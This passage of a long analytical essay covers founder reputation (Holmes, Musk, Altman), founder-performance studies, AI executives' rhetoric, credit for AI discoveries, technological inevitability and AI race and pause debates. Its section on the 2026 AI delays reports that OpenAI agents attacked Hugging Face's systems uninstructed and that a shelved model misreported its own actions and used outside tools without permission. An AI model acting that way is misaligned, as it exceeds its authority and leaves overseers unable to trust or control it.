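Reputation can soften a punishment too. In 2018 Musk wrote on Twitter that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private, and the SEC charged him with misleading investors. To settle, he and Tesla each paid $20 million, and he gave up the chairmanship for three years but remained chief executive. The SEC's chairman, Jay Clayton, explained the settlement partly by saying that a company's future may depend on the skills of particular people. That was probably true of Tesla, but this reasoning also means that a founder whom investors consider essential can expect gentler treatment than a manager they could replace.

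### Elizabeth Holmes and Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes left Stanford at 19 and in 2003 founded Theranos, which promised to run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood. She dressed like Steve Jobs and called her testing machine the Edison. MedVenture Associates, a medical technology fund, turned her down early on after she couldn't answer its technical questions. Much of the later money came from rich investors with no background in diagnostics, including the Walton and DeVos families and Rupert Murdoch. Her board included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, but almost nobody who knew about blood testing.

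Fortune put Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes on its cover in June 2014, and investors valued the company at about $9 billion that year. According to the SEC's later complaint, Theranos sent possible investors a binder that included articles from the Wall Street Journal, Wired and Fortune, all based on interviews with Holmes. Investors could take the articles as independent confirmation, but Holmes was the source for most of their content.

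Elizabeth Holmes could have supplied better evidence at any time. In February 2015 the medical researcher John Ioannidis complained in a leading journal that Theranos had published almost nothing that other scientists could check. That October John Carreyrou reported in the Wall Street Journal that at the end of 2014 the company had been using its own device, the Edison, for only 15 of its more than 240 tests. It ran most of the others on machines from other manufacturers. The SEC found that Theranos had taken in a little over $100,000 in 2014, though Holmes had told investors to expect more than $100 million that year.

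Theranos's directors could do little to restrain Elizabeth Holmes, because she had held over 99 per cent of the votes since late 2013. A jury convicted her in January 2022 of defrauding investors, and a judge sentenced her to more than eleven years in prison. Specialists who asked technical questions mostly did not invest, while people who could not have assessed the evidence relied on reputation instead.

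### Elon Musk and SpaceX

Musk founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002 and put about $100 million of his own money into it. Its first three launches failed. The fourth reached orbit in September 2008, when the company was nearly out of money. That December, NASA awarded SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station. SpaceX landed a booster from an orbital launch in 2015, flew astronauts in 2020, and by 2024 was making about half of the world's orbital launches.

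Musk's reputation helped in 2002, but after that anybody could see whether a SpaceX rocket had reached orbit, and NASA paid the company by milestone from 2006. Theranos differed mainly in that its customers couldn't tell whether a blood test was right.

Lewis says Musk is "not purely a lucky idiot", and that his personal qualities contributed a good deal to his success. She also stresses that taxpayers' money assured SpaceX's future at its lowest point. The two points are compatible. Jeff Bezos, who had far more money, founded a rival, Blue Origin, two years before Musk founded SpaceX, but it did not reach orbit until January 2025. This one comparison can't separate Musk's contribution from that of engineers such as Tom Mueller, who led the work on SpaceX's engines, but it suggests that a rich founder and public demand for rockets were not enough for success.

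Elon Musk's record is much weaker outside engineering. He bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022, and within two years the fund manager Fidelity had cut the value of its stake by nearly 80 per cent. Before the 2024 election he said he could cut at least $2 trillion from federal spending. President Trump then gave him a leading role in a cost-cutting programme, but federal spending rose in 2025. Building rockets and cutting budgets require different knowledge, so there was little reason to expect success with one to carry over to the other.

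### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, a co-founder, on Friday 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board controlled the company through a non-profit and had no duty to its investors, so it formally had the power to dismiss him. By Monday, Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman was back by Wednesday, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

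Staff and investors acted as though only Sam Altman could run OpenAI, but they had other reasons to want him back after the board dismissed him. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and his dismissal put the deal at risk. The directors had also given no details of what he had done, so staff had little reason to question their loyalty to him. A law firm later reviewed the events and reported that the board had lost trust in Altman, but that his conduct did not require his removal.

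The employees' threat to leave OpenAI could work whether or not Altman was uniquely able. Each employee only had to expect the others to leave, since a laboratory is worth very little without its researchers. Once enough people expected this, Altman was irreplaceable that week. OpenAI has kept growing since losing its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, but nobody has tested how it would do without Altman.

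### Do founder-led firms do better?

The consultancy Bain calculated in 2016 that, over fifteen years, large American companies in which the founder was still deeply involved had performed 3.1 times better on the stock market than the rest. The figure is popular with founders, but boards usually replace founders who do badly, so it partly measures which founders kept their positions.

More careful studies find a smaller advantage. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach (2009) found that shares in large American companies with a founder as chief executive beat comparable investments by 8.3 per cent a year from 1993 to 2002, or by 4.4 per cent after he allowed for other differences between the firms. Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira (2009) tried to separate cause from effect by using the number of founders a company had and the share of them who had died. Both affect whether a founder is in charge,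 but should have little to do with the company's current performance. They still found that having a founder as chief executive improved performance.

Founders can clearly matter a great deal to young firms without being the best people to control them for ever. Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide followed Norwegian firms after the deaths of more than 500 entrepreneurs and found large, lasting damage to the businesses. But Noam Wasserman (2017) studied 6,130 American start-ups and found that investors valued a company 17 to 22 per cent lower for each level of control its founders kept, the levels being the board and the chief executive's job.

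None of these studies measures fame, but Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate (2009) came closer by following chief executives who had won awards from the business press. After the award, their companies did worse than before, and worse than those of similar executives who hadn't won. The winners earned more and spent more time writing books and sitting on other companies' boards. The decline was worst where shareholders had little power. Not all the winners were founders, but an admired founder who holds most of the votes closely resembles the winners whose shareholders had little power.

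### Two studies of executives' essays

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, about a thousand words long, with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is at least ten times longer. It uses critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading that examines how a text's wording supports its writer's position. In Barkett's view, Altman writes like a prophet and Amodei like a scientist, but he found the same four moves in both essays.

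| Move | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exemption | Rejects the part of prophet, then plays it | Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then forecasts a doubling of the human lifespan |
| Teleological naturalisation | Presents AGI as the next stage of history and leaves out the companies' choices | Altman sums up decades of disputed research as "deep learning worked" |
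| Qualified acknowledgment | Admits a risk and immediately outweighs it | Altman expects serious problems, but "the upside is so tremendous" |
| Implicit indispensability | Describes a future that needs firms like the writer's, without mentioning their commercial interests | Amodei mentions Anthropic only twice |

Barkett argues that if the essays reflected only taste or public relations, two rivals with different attitudes to risk would have written less similar ones. He concludes that their companies' position pushes the leaders towards this kind of essay. He didn't compare them with essays by other kinds of writer, though, and a health minister promising a new hospital programme might well make most of the same rhetorical moves. He also notes that his method can't show whether readers were persuaded.

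In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) examined how powerful people in AI write about this doctrine, which is an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems. He identified 19 executives and investors with direct power over AI, then chose two texts by each of the seven who had written most on the subject. The texts date from 2017 to 2025. He labelled sentences as for or against the doctrine and counted each label per thousand words, giving double weight to the more forceful sentences.

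A text's adherence score is its total points for minus its total points against. Its balance is the smaller total divided by the sum of the two, and ranges from 0 for a one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one. In his worked example, a text with 10 points for and 5 against scores 5 on adherence and 0.33 on balance.

The typical text moderately favoured the doctrine, but the texts varied widely. Ten of the 14 combined a near-utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. All except Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* acknowledged risks, but each then managed, justified or resolved the concern in a way that favoured technology. Five of the seven authors became more favourable over time, though two texts each can't establish a trend, and the researcher warns that authors also adapt to their audience.

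Oddly, the scoring gives as many points for proposing a technical fix for a problem as for dismissing the problem altogether. An executive who answers a worry about hacking by proposing better security would therefore look as doctrinaire as one who says that only ignorant people worry about it.

The two studies agree about Altman's essay and disagree about Amodei's. Pérez-Urbina calls Amodei's essay "Benign Techno-Optimism" because he tempers his hopes with non-technological solutions and denies that technology leads inevitably to progress. Barkett thinks Amodei's reservations make no difference. Each is right about part of the essay. Amodei limits his forecast when he writes that he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself. But on medicine, he expects 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten, and says he is open to the idea of a thousand.

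### Should executives publish their views?

The public would be worse off if these founders said nothing. They decide what their companies build, and they have seen systems and test results that outsiders haven't. A published forecast also gives critics something to check, as with Amodei's prediction about code. Barkett agrees that Altman and Amodei aren't wrong to publish their visions, but he doesn't want those visions to replace wider public deliberation. He wants settings where the companies have to appear openly as commercial interests and people can point out that the companies' plans are choices.

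Malik is more suspicious. In November 2025 Amodei told the television programme 60 Minutes that he was uncomfortable with a few companies making such decisions, adding, "No one elected me." Malik calls this kind of confession "inoculation against scrutiny", because it makes the speaker seem too honest to need checking. It may well have that effect on some viewers. But if both denying and admitting the problem are self-serving, nothing Amodei said could count in his favour. His admission is not a reason for outsiders to skip inspecting the company, nor is it evidence of what they would find.

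### Credit for an enzyme

AI companies now give their products the kind of credit that magazine profiles give founders. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the work as done "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes, so the comparison suggested that the discovery was valuable, although nobody yet knew what the new enzymes did. About 950 copies of Claude searched DNA databases for 21 hours. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), people did all the laboratory work.

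Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected within days. He had worked on the enzymes for four years, and his team had often used Claude in that work, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's report *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026). He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the team had shared with the model (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). In that report, he did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them.

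If Anthropic is right, this may be an ordinary simultaneous discovery. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the discovery is still real, but Anthropic's scientists deserve more of the credit and Claude less. The full instructions and logs would do a lot to settle how much people steered the agents.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer its own version, because it sells Claude and doesn't sell its biologists' time. Edison's investors had a similar reason to put his name alone on his laboratory's work. *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), the Japanese edition of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a wider habit among AI companies of presenting their systems as discoverers in their own right, where scientists would present a microscope as a tool. Some critics reply that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of instruments. However, a model that chooses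 which sequences to examine does more than a microscope.

### Authorship in mathematics

Mathematicians also have to decide who gets credit, because every paper must name its authors. Etingof and Gerovitch of MIT write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that language models can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed and thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for people.

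The companies' two biggest results of the autumn differed in who was credited. OpenAI attributed its Navier–Stokes solution to an unreleased model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough* (Wright, 2026) reported the next day. According to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), Levent Alpöge announced on his personal website that he had found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis working with Claude, so readers know whom to question about the result.

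The usual argument against listing models as authors is about responsibility. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that AI systems can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions, and that the people who use them should supervise them, disclose what they did and answer for the result. This rules out Claude as an author, but it is less clear whether it rules out OpenAI's practice, since a company can correct a paper or be sued even though it can't explain a proof in person. The argument is also about who should answer for errors, so a reader could accept it and still think that the model had the decisive idea.

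In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University in Beijing, proposes subtracting from a paper everything that standard AI tools can reproduce and crediting people only for what is left, such as choosing the problem or finding a decisive new way to state it. People would get no credit for the reproducible parts even if they did them by hand. Credit would shrink as models improved, and two people who did identical work a year apart could receive very different amounts.

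András Juhász of Oxford cares less about who gets the credit. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he admits that mathematicians, himself included, fear for their jobs, but thinks they often confuse this fear with the purpose of their subject. He would welcome discoveries made by people, AI or both, as long as they add to public knowledge and understanding.

Etingof and Gerovitch think that AI will push mathematics away from its "ownership culture", in which careers depend on who proved what first. They propose that departments judge job candidates on talks, discussion, oral examination and mentoring as well as papers. That would make it harder to get a job with theorems a machine had proved, but it would also favour people who, like Holmes, perform well in person.

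## Is technological progress inevitable?

People who take credit for AI often also say that it was coming anyway. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that December, and the email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company. Altman was making an inevitability claim, a claim that a particular technology will arrive whatever anyone decides, and using it as a reason to build the technology himself.

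### Four meanings of "inevitable"

Someone who calls a technology inevitable may mean that people will invent it sooner or later, that it will arrive by a certain time, that most people will use it, or that it will take a particular form. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

The American telephone company AT&T showed a video telephone, the Picturephone, at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and began selling the service in Pittsburgh in 1970. Only a few hundred customers signed up. Video calls became common about forty years later, mostly through free software on laptops and phones. AT&T was right that people would make video calls, but wrong about when, and wrong that they would rent a special set to do it. The form a technology will take can also be uncertain, as it was with cars. In 1900 American factories built more steam cars and more electric cars than petrol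 ones, so a buyer that year had little reason to think the petrol engine was bound to become the standard.

Forecasts of AGI predict whether and when somebody will build it. Rapid progress in the laboratories doesn't settle whether a school should put a chatbot in its classrooms, or whether people will get AI as a subscription from a few very large companies, as models that anyone can download, or as specialised tools that each do one job. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) argues that what AI systems do mainly results from design decisions, so society can govern them. Its account of what the systems can do is badly out of date, but people still make the design decisions.

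### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. The organisers of the 1933 world's fair in Chicago printed a blunt version in their guidebook, as the motto "Science Finds, Industry Applies, Man Conforms". They also wrote that "genius invents", which combined determinism with the genius myth. A sculpture in the Hall of Science showed a large robot pushing a man and a woman forward. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed that year, and many people blamed machines, so the scientists and businessmen who planned the fair had some reason to present conforming as natural.

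The economist Robert Heilbroner wrote a much more careful defence, *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He asked whether inventions have to come in a fixed order, and whether the machines of a period determine what kind of society it has. He came close to answering yes to the first question, and thought that technology followed "one and only one grand avenue of advance". His reasons were that several people often make the same invention at once, that inventions rarely appear far ahead of their time, and that people can often foresee in outline what will come next.

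Heilbroner was more cautious about how far technology shapes society. Steam-powered factories need a certain kind of workforce and supervision, but a society also influences which machines its engineers work on. He concluded that determinism applies to only one period of history, in which capitalism had set technical change loose while "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". If he was right, a technology can look unstoppable simply because the institutions that could stop it don't exist yet.

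Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx, who edited *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), placed determinist views of technology on a scale from hard to soft. Hard determinists treat technology itself as the cause of change and its results as unavoidable. Soft determinists agree that technology has great effects, but point out that people built it for economic, political and cultural reasons.

Scholars have mostly given up hard technological determinism, but people outside universities still often use it. In *Technological Determinism Is Dead; Long Live Technological Determinism* (2008), Sally Wyatt, who studies digital technology at Maastricht University, describes four ways people use determinism. Some use it to justify decisions, as when a manager blames new software for redundancies. Others use it to describe how they think history works, to guide research that starts from the tools a society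 had, or to complain that technology has escaped political control. Refuting determinism as an account of history doesn't stop managers from using it to justify redundancies.

Shoshana Zuboff calls technology companies' claims that technological progress is inevitable "inevitabilism". In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she criticised companies that described a world of constantly connected sensors as inevitable. She argued that people have long presented technology as a force of nature, for which nobody is accountable, to "erase the fingerprints of power". She interviewed more than fifty data scientists and engineers, and reported that nearly all of them saw the talk of inevitability as cover for commercial aims. Their views are decent evidence of the companies' motives, but not of whether technological progress is inevitable.

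In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, explained how economic and military competition could sometimes make determinism true. If a technology makes an army or a company much stronger, rivals that refuse it lose wars or customers, so in the long run the survivors are mostly those that adopted it, regardless of what anyone wanted. He expects this effect to be clearest across whole societies and long periods, and weaker in a single town or decade, where people visibly argue about their tools and change them.

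Japan fits this fairly well. Its rulers let gunmaking decline during the long peace of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when no foreign rival threatened them, and hurried to get modern weapons after American warships arrived in 1853. If Dafoe is right, people can most easily refuse a technology when it gives little advantage over rivals, or when rivals can hold one another to an agreement.

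Inevitability claims may also narrow the choices that officials consider. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites research by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who found that China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable in their policy papers. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one text from each of three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed AI up; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies harms AI already causes. They conclude that all three camps treat AI's path as predetermined.

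That conclusion fits the government papers better than the three camps. MIRI says it wants an "off switch" and an international halt, and DAIR says it wants people to be free to refuse harmful systems. MIRI does confidently predict what superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would do if somebody built it, but that prediction is compatible with nobody building it.

### What simultaneous invention supports

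Critics who reject both the genius myth and the inevitability claim rely on evidence that has been used to support the second. Their best argument against the lone genius is that several people were close to making most famous inventions, but Heilbroner used the same evidence to argue that inventions follow a fixed path. A critic who says that someone else would have invented the electric light without Edison seems to concede that its invention was inevitable.

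In Derek de Solla Price's model of blindfolded apple-pickers, if an average of *λ* people are on course to make a particular invention, the chance that nobody makes it is e^(−*λ*). With an average of five people, that chance is 0.7 per cent, and if one of them gives up, it rises to 1.8 per cent. But if hardly anybody tries, so that the average is 0.1, the chance is 90 per cent. Removing one inventor therefore makes very little difference, but if nearly everyone decides not to try, the invention probably won't be made.

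Real teams copy and race each other, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the logic still holds. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that a technology will arrive whatever any one person or company decides, but it is no evidence that the technology would arrive if everybody decided against it. Lists of multiple discoveries also can't include anything that people chose not to pursue.

| Meaning of "inevitable" | Does simultaneous invention support it? |
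|---|---|
| Somebody will invent it | Yes, as long as several teams keep trying |
| It will arrive by a certain time | Only roughly, because rivals were often years apart |
| Most people will use it | No, because two people can invent the same thing and sell it to nobody |
| It will take a particular form | No; Swan's early lamp had a thick, low-resistance rod and Edison's had a thin, high-resistance thread |

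The evidence on scientists who died early actually counts against the claim about form, because their fields went in a different direction without them.

### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

Altman's 2015 email was a short version of an argument that AI companies still use. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. If we stop, somebody else will build it.
2. They will build it so soon that our stopping gains very little time.
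3. The result will be worse if they build it first.
4. Our taking part doesn't make the race faster or more dangerous.
5. Nobody can get all the developers to slow down together.

The conclusion is that a careful developer should keep building.

There is good evidence that somebody else would build advanced AI if one company stopped. In a passage reposted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But people can be wrong about a rival. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany had largely given up the attempt in 1942. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this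 in late 1944, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

How fast a rival progresses can also depend on how fast the leader does. A company can train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, or steal the stronger model. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks Chinese companies have started to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder, but gives no figures to support this. If the commenter is right, some of what "somebody else" would build depends on the leader building it first.

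Even if somebody will build a dangerous technology eventually, the date still matters. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explains that a pause made little sense to him in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two, used well, would greatly reduce the risk. But a company that stops alone gains at most the few months its nearest rival needs to catch up, so the premise that somebody will build the technology anyway is much stronger for one company than for all of them together.

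In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states such as China must not build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Who builds AI first matters a great deal if the danger is a government using it to dominate others, but much less if the danger is that nobody can control it.

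Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, makes that objection on behalf of the AI Futures Project. He thinks developers need many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe and the American lead over China is far shorter, so building it first wouldn't solve the problem. He wants the United States to pause research as soon as possible, try very hard to reach a deal with China, and resume only if that fails, as slowly as it can without losing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

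Every developer can also easily believe that a rival would do worse. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI so that Google wouldn't be first. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, with a stronger emphasis on safety. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and announced xAI that July. In each case the founders had a reason to distrust the existing companies, but their new company added to the competition.

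Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He defends this with what he calls the "Race to the Top". When new recruits say they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety work, and that this is not worth it if the safety work isn't good enough. The claim that progress is inevitable helps make itself true here, since telling rivals that a race is under way gives them a reason to speed up.

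That leaves the premise that nobody can get everyone to slow down together. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on ways to pace development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. A made-up example gives one company's payoffs:

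| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Each company gets more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 if both had slowed down. But the example leaves out danger. Suppose that any race has a probability *p* of causing a disaster that leaves everybody with nothing. If the rival races, the company expects 2(1−*p*) from racing and 1−*p* from slowing, so it still races. If the rival slows, the company expects 4(1−*p*) from racing and 3 from slowing, so it slows whenever *p* is more than a quarter. Above that level, both companies will slow down if each trusts the other to do the same, so they mainly need a way to check. Below it, each would cheat if it could, so they need penalties as well.

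*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, suggests halting dangerous advances while keeping today's safe uses. The United States and China would limit the computing power that developers use in training, and verify this by tracking the specialised chips. Chips are easier to track than software because only a few factories can make the best ones. Semafor reports that the AI Futures Project wants the two countries to pause frontier research temporarily. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using the existing American dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification. It is unclear whether either government would accept inspections on that scale.

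Someone could also accept every premise and still reject the conclusion. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Anyone who judges only by results will tell George to accept. Williams thought this overlooked that George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he isn't for the other chemist's. An AI researcher could refuse to help build a system on the same grounds, even if the refusal didn't delay it at all.

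### Technologies that people held back

The American supersonic airliner is a fair test of the race argument, because its supporters warned that foreign manufacturers would otherwise take the market. President Kennedy announced the project in June 1963, after Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde. In 1964 officials tested public reaction by flying military jets over Oklahoma City for six months, causing up to eight sonic booms a day. About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could never learn to live with the booms. Congress cut off funding in March 1971, after the government had spent close to a billion dollars.

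Other countries did build supersonic airliners. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, and the Soviet Tu-144 did so for less than a year. But airlines put only 14 Concordes into service, whereas American officials had expected a market for about 500 supersonic airliners. The market stayed small partly because of government decisions, including a 1973 American ban on civil supersonic flight over land. The United States lost very little by stopping, because although the supporters were right that others would build the aircraft, they overestimated how many people would use it.

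Human reproductive cloning hasn't happened, as far as anyone can show. Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001, and dozens of other countries have also banned it, though the United States has no federal law against it. Researchers in Shanghai cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018, so a human clone is probably possible.

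Other factors besides the bans also discouraged human cloning. Dolly the sheep was the only success in 277 attempts, many cloned animals die young, and few parents want a clone. No country would gain much power over its rivals by cloning people. One person can still break such a rule, as the Chinese scientist He Jiankui showed in 2018 when he announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. No industry followed him, and a Chinese court later jailed him for three years.

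Biological weapons are closer to the AI case, because armies had a reason to want them. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and most countries have since joined the 1972 convention that bans such weapons. The convention has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The United States could safely stop alone because it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet programme is a strong reason to doubt any agreement on AI that relies only on promises.

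### The AI delays of 2026

Governments and companies both held back AI models in 2026. The Trump administration's export controls led to a suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026), and officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being instructed to. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and slowed work on it.

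On 28 September OpenAI shelved a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports two reasons from Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said it would concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

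OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for GPT-6.1 Astra's successor, on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving Astra. Despite heavy competitive pressure, the company had refused to sell a finished product in an unsafe form. It did not give up the abilities Astra offered, and its customers waited only a few weeks longer for them.

Anthropic's delay came earlier in the process, before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more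 than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project estimated how much these measures would delay dangerous capabilities. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's forecasting model to estimate how much the waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

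| Measure | Lifland's median estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | None given |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) | About 2 months for AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work | 126 days |

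The pretraining delay has so little effect in the forecasting model because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. Waiting periods add up from one AI model to the next, but researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only a little worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals wouldn't provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. Both estimates depend on the same forecasting model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The group that built the forecasting model favours a much longer slowdown.

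Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, which is hard to reconcile with Lifland's estimate. If the delay sets Anthropic back only a few days of progress, it barely weakens the company's position, and Anthropic could slow down much more before a rival overtook it. If Amodei is right about the size of the setback, the delay probably does more for safety than the AI Futures Project thinks. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, dismisses both measures. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

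Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since a company that has just finished one round of pretraining might spend the next few weeks on other work anyway. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement. Anthropic has begun giving independent evaluators roughly the access its employees have, and those evaluators could check the training schedule.

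## How earlier industries told the story of their technologies

Most Americans buy their electricity from a private company and walk in the road only to cross it. These arrangements look inevitable because people have forgotten the arguments over them. In the 1920s people were still fighting over both, and the industries with the most to gain ran large campaigns to win. After the Second World War, the promoters of nuclear power, computers and cigarettes ran campaigns of their own. Critics of AI companies often use this history, especially that of tobacco, as a guide to what the companies are doing now.

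### Who should own the power stations

By the 1920s electricity was a large industry, and Americans disagreed about who should own it. The historian David Nye sets out both cases in *Public Relations as Covert Political Communication*. Supporters of public ownership compared power stations to fire departments and water mains. They argued that everybody needed the service and a town could hardly support several competing networks, so a private owner would have a monopoly and could in effect tax every household. Opponents replied that politicians would give the jobs to their friends and keep rates too low to pay for new equipment. Nye thinks either side could have been right in the abstract, so people mostly argued from examples of towns where public power had been cheaper or more expensive.

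The National Electric Light Association (NELA) represented more than 500 private utilities, which produced over 90 per cent of US electricity. It told the public that private companies gave better service and that public ownership led towards socialism. In *The Big Myth*, reviewed in DeSmog's *How the Electric Utilities Industry Created One of the ‘Largest’ Propaganda Campaigns* (2023), the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that NELA wanted both to give its members a good name and to change how Americans thought about "private property, capitalism, and regulation".

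NELA mostly hid its part in the campaign. It supported a news agency in the Northwest that sent free articles to newspapers, whose editors often didn't know the source. In 1923 New England papers printed the equivalent of 156 full pages of such material. More than a tenth of it appeared as editorials and as letters from prominent citizens, and the publicity committee's staff had written many of the letters. NELA also paid speakers, courted professors and encouraged the rewriting of school textbooks. Time's *Indoctrination of Youth* explained that the campaign started with schools because children who learned that state ownership was "Bolshevism" would accept private utilities as a matter of course once they were taxpayers.

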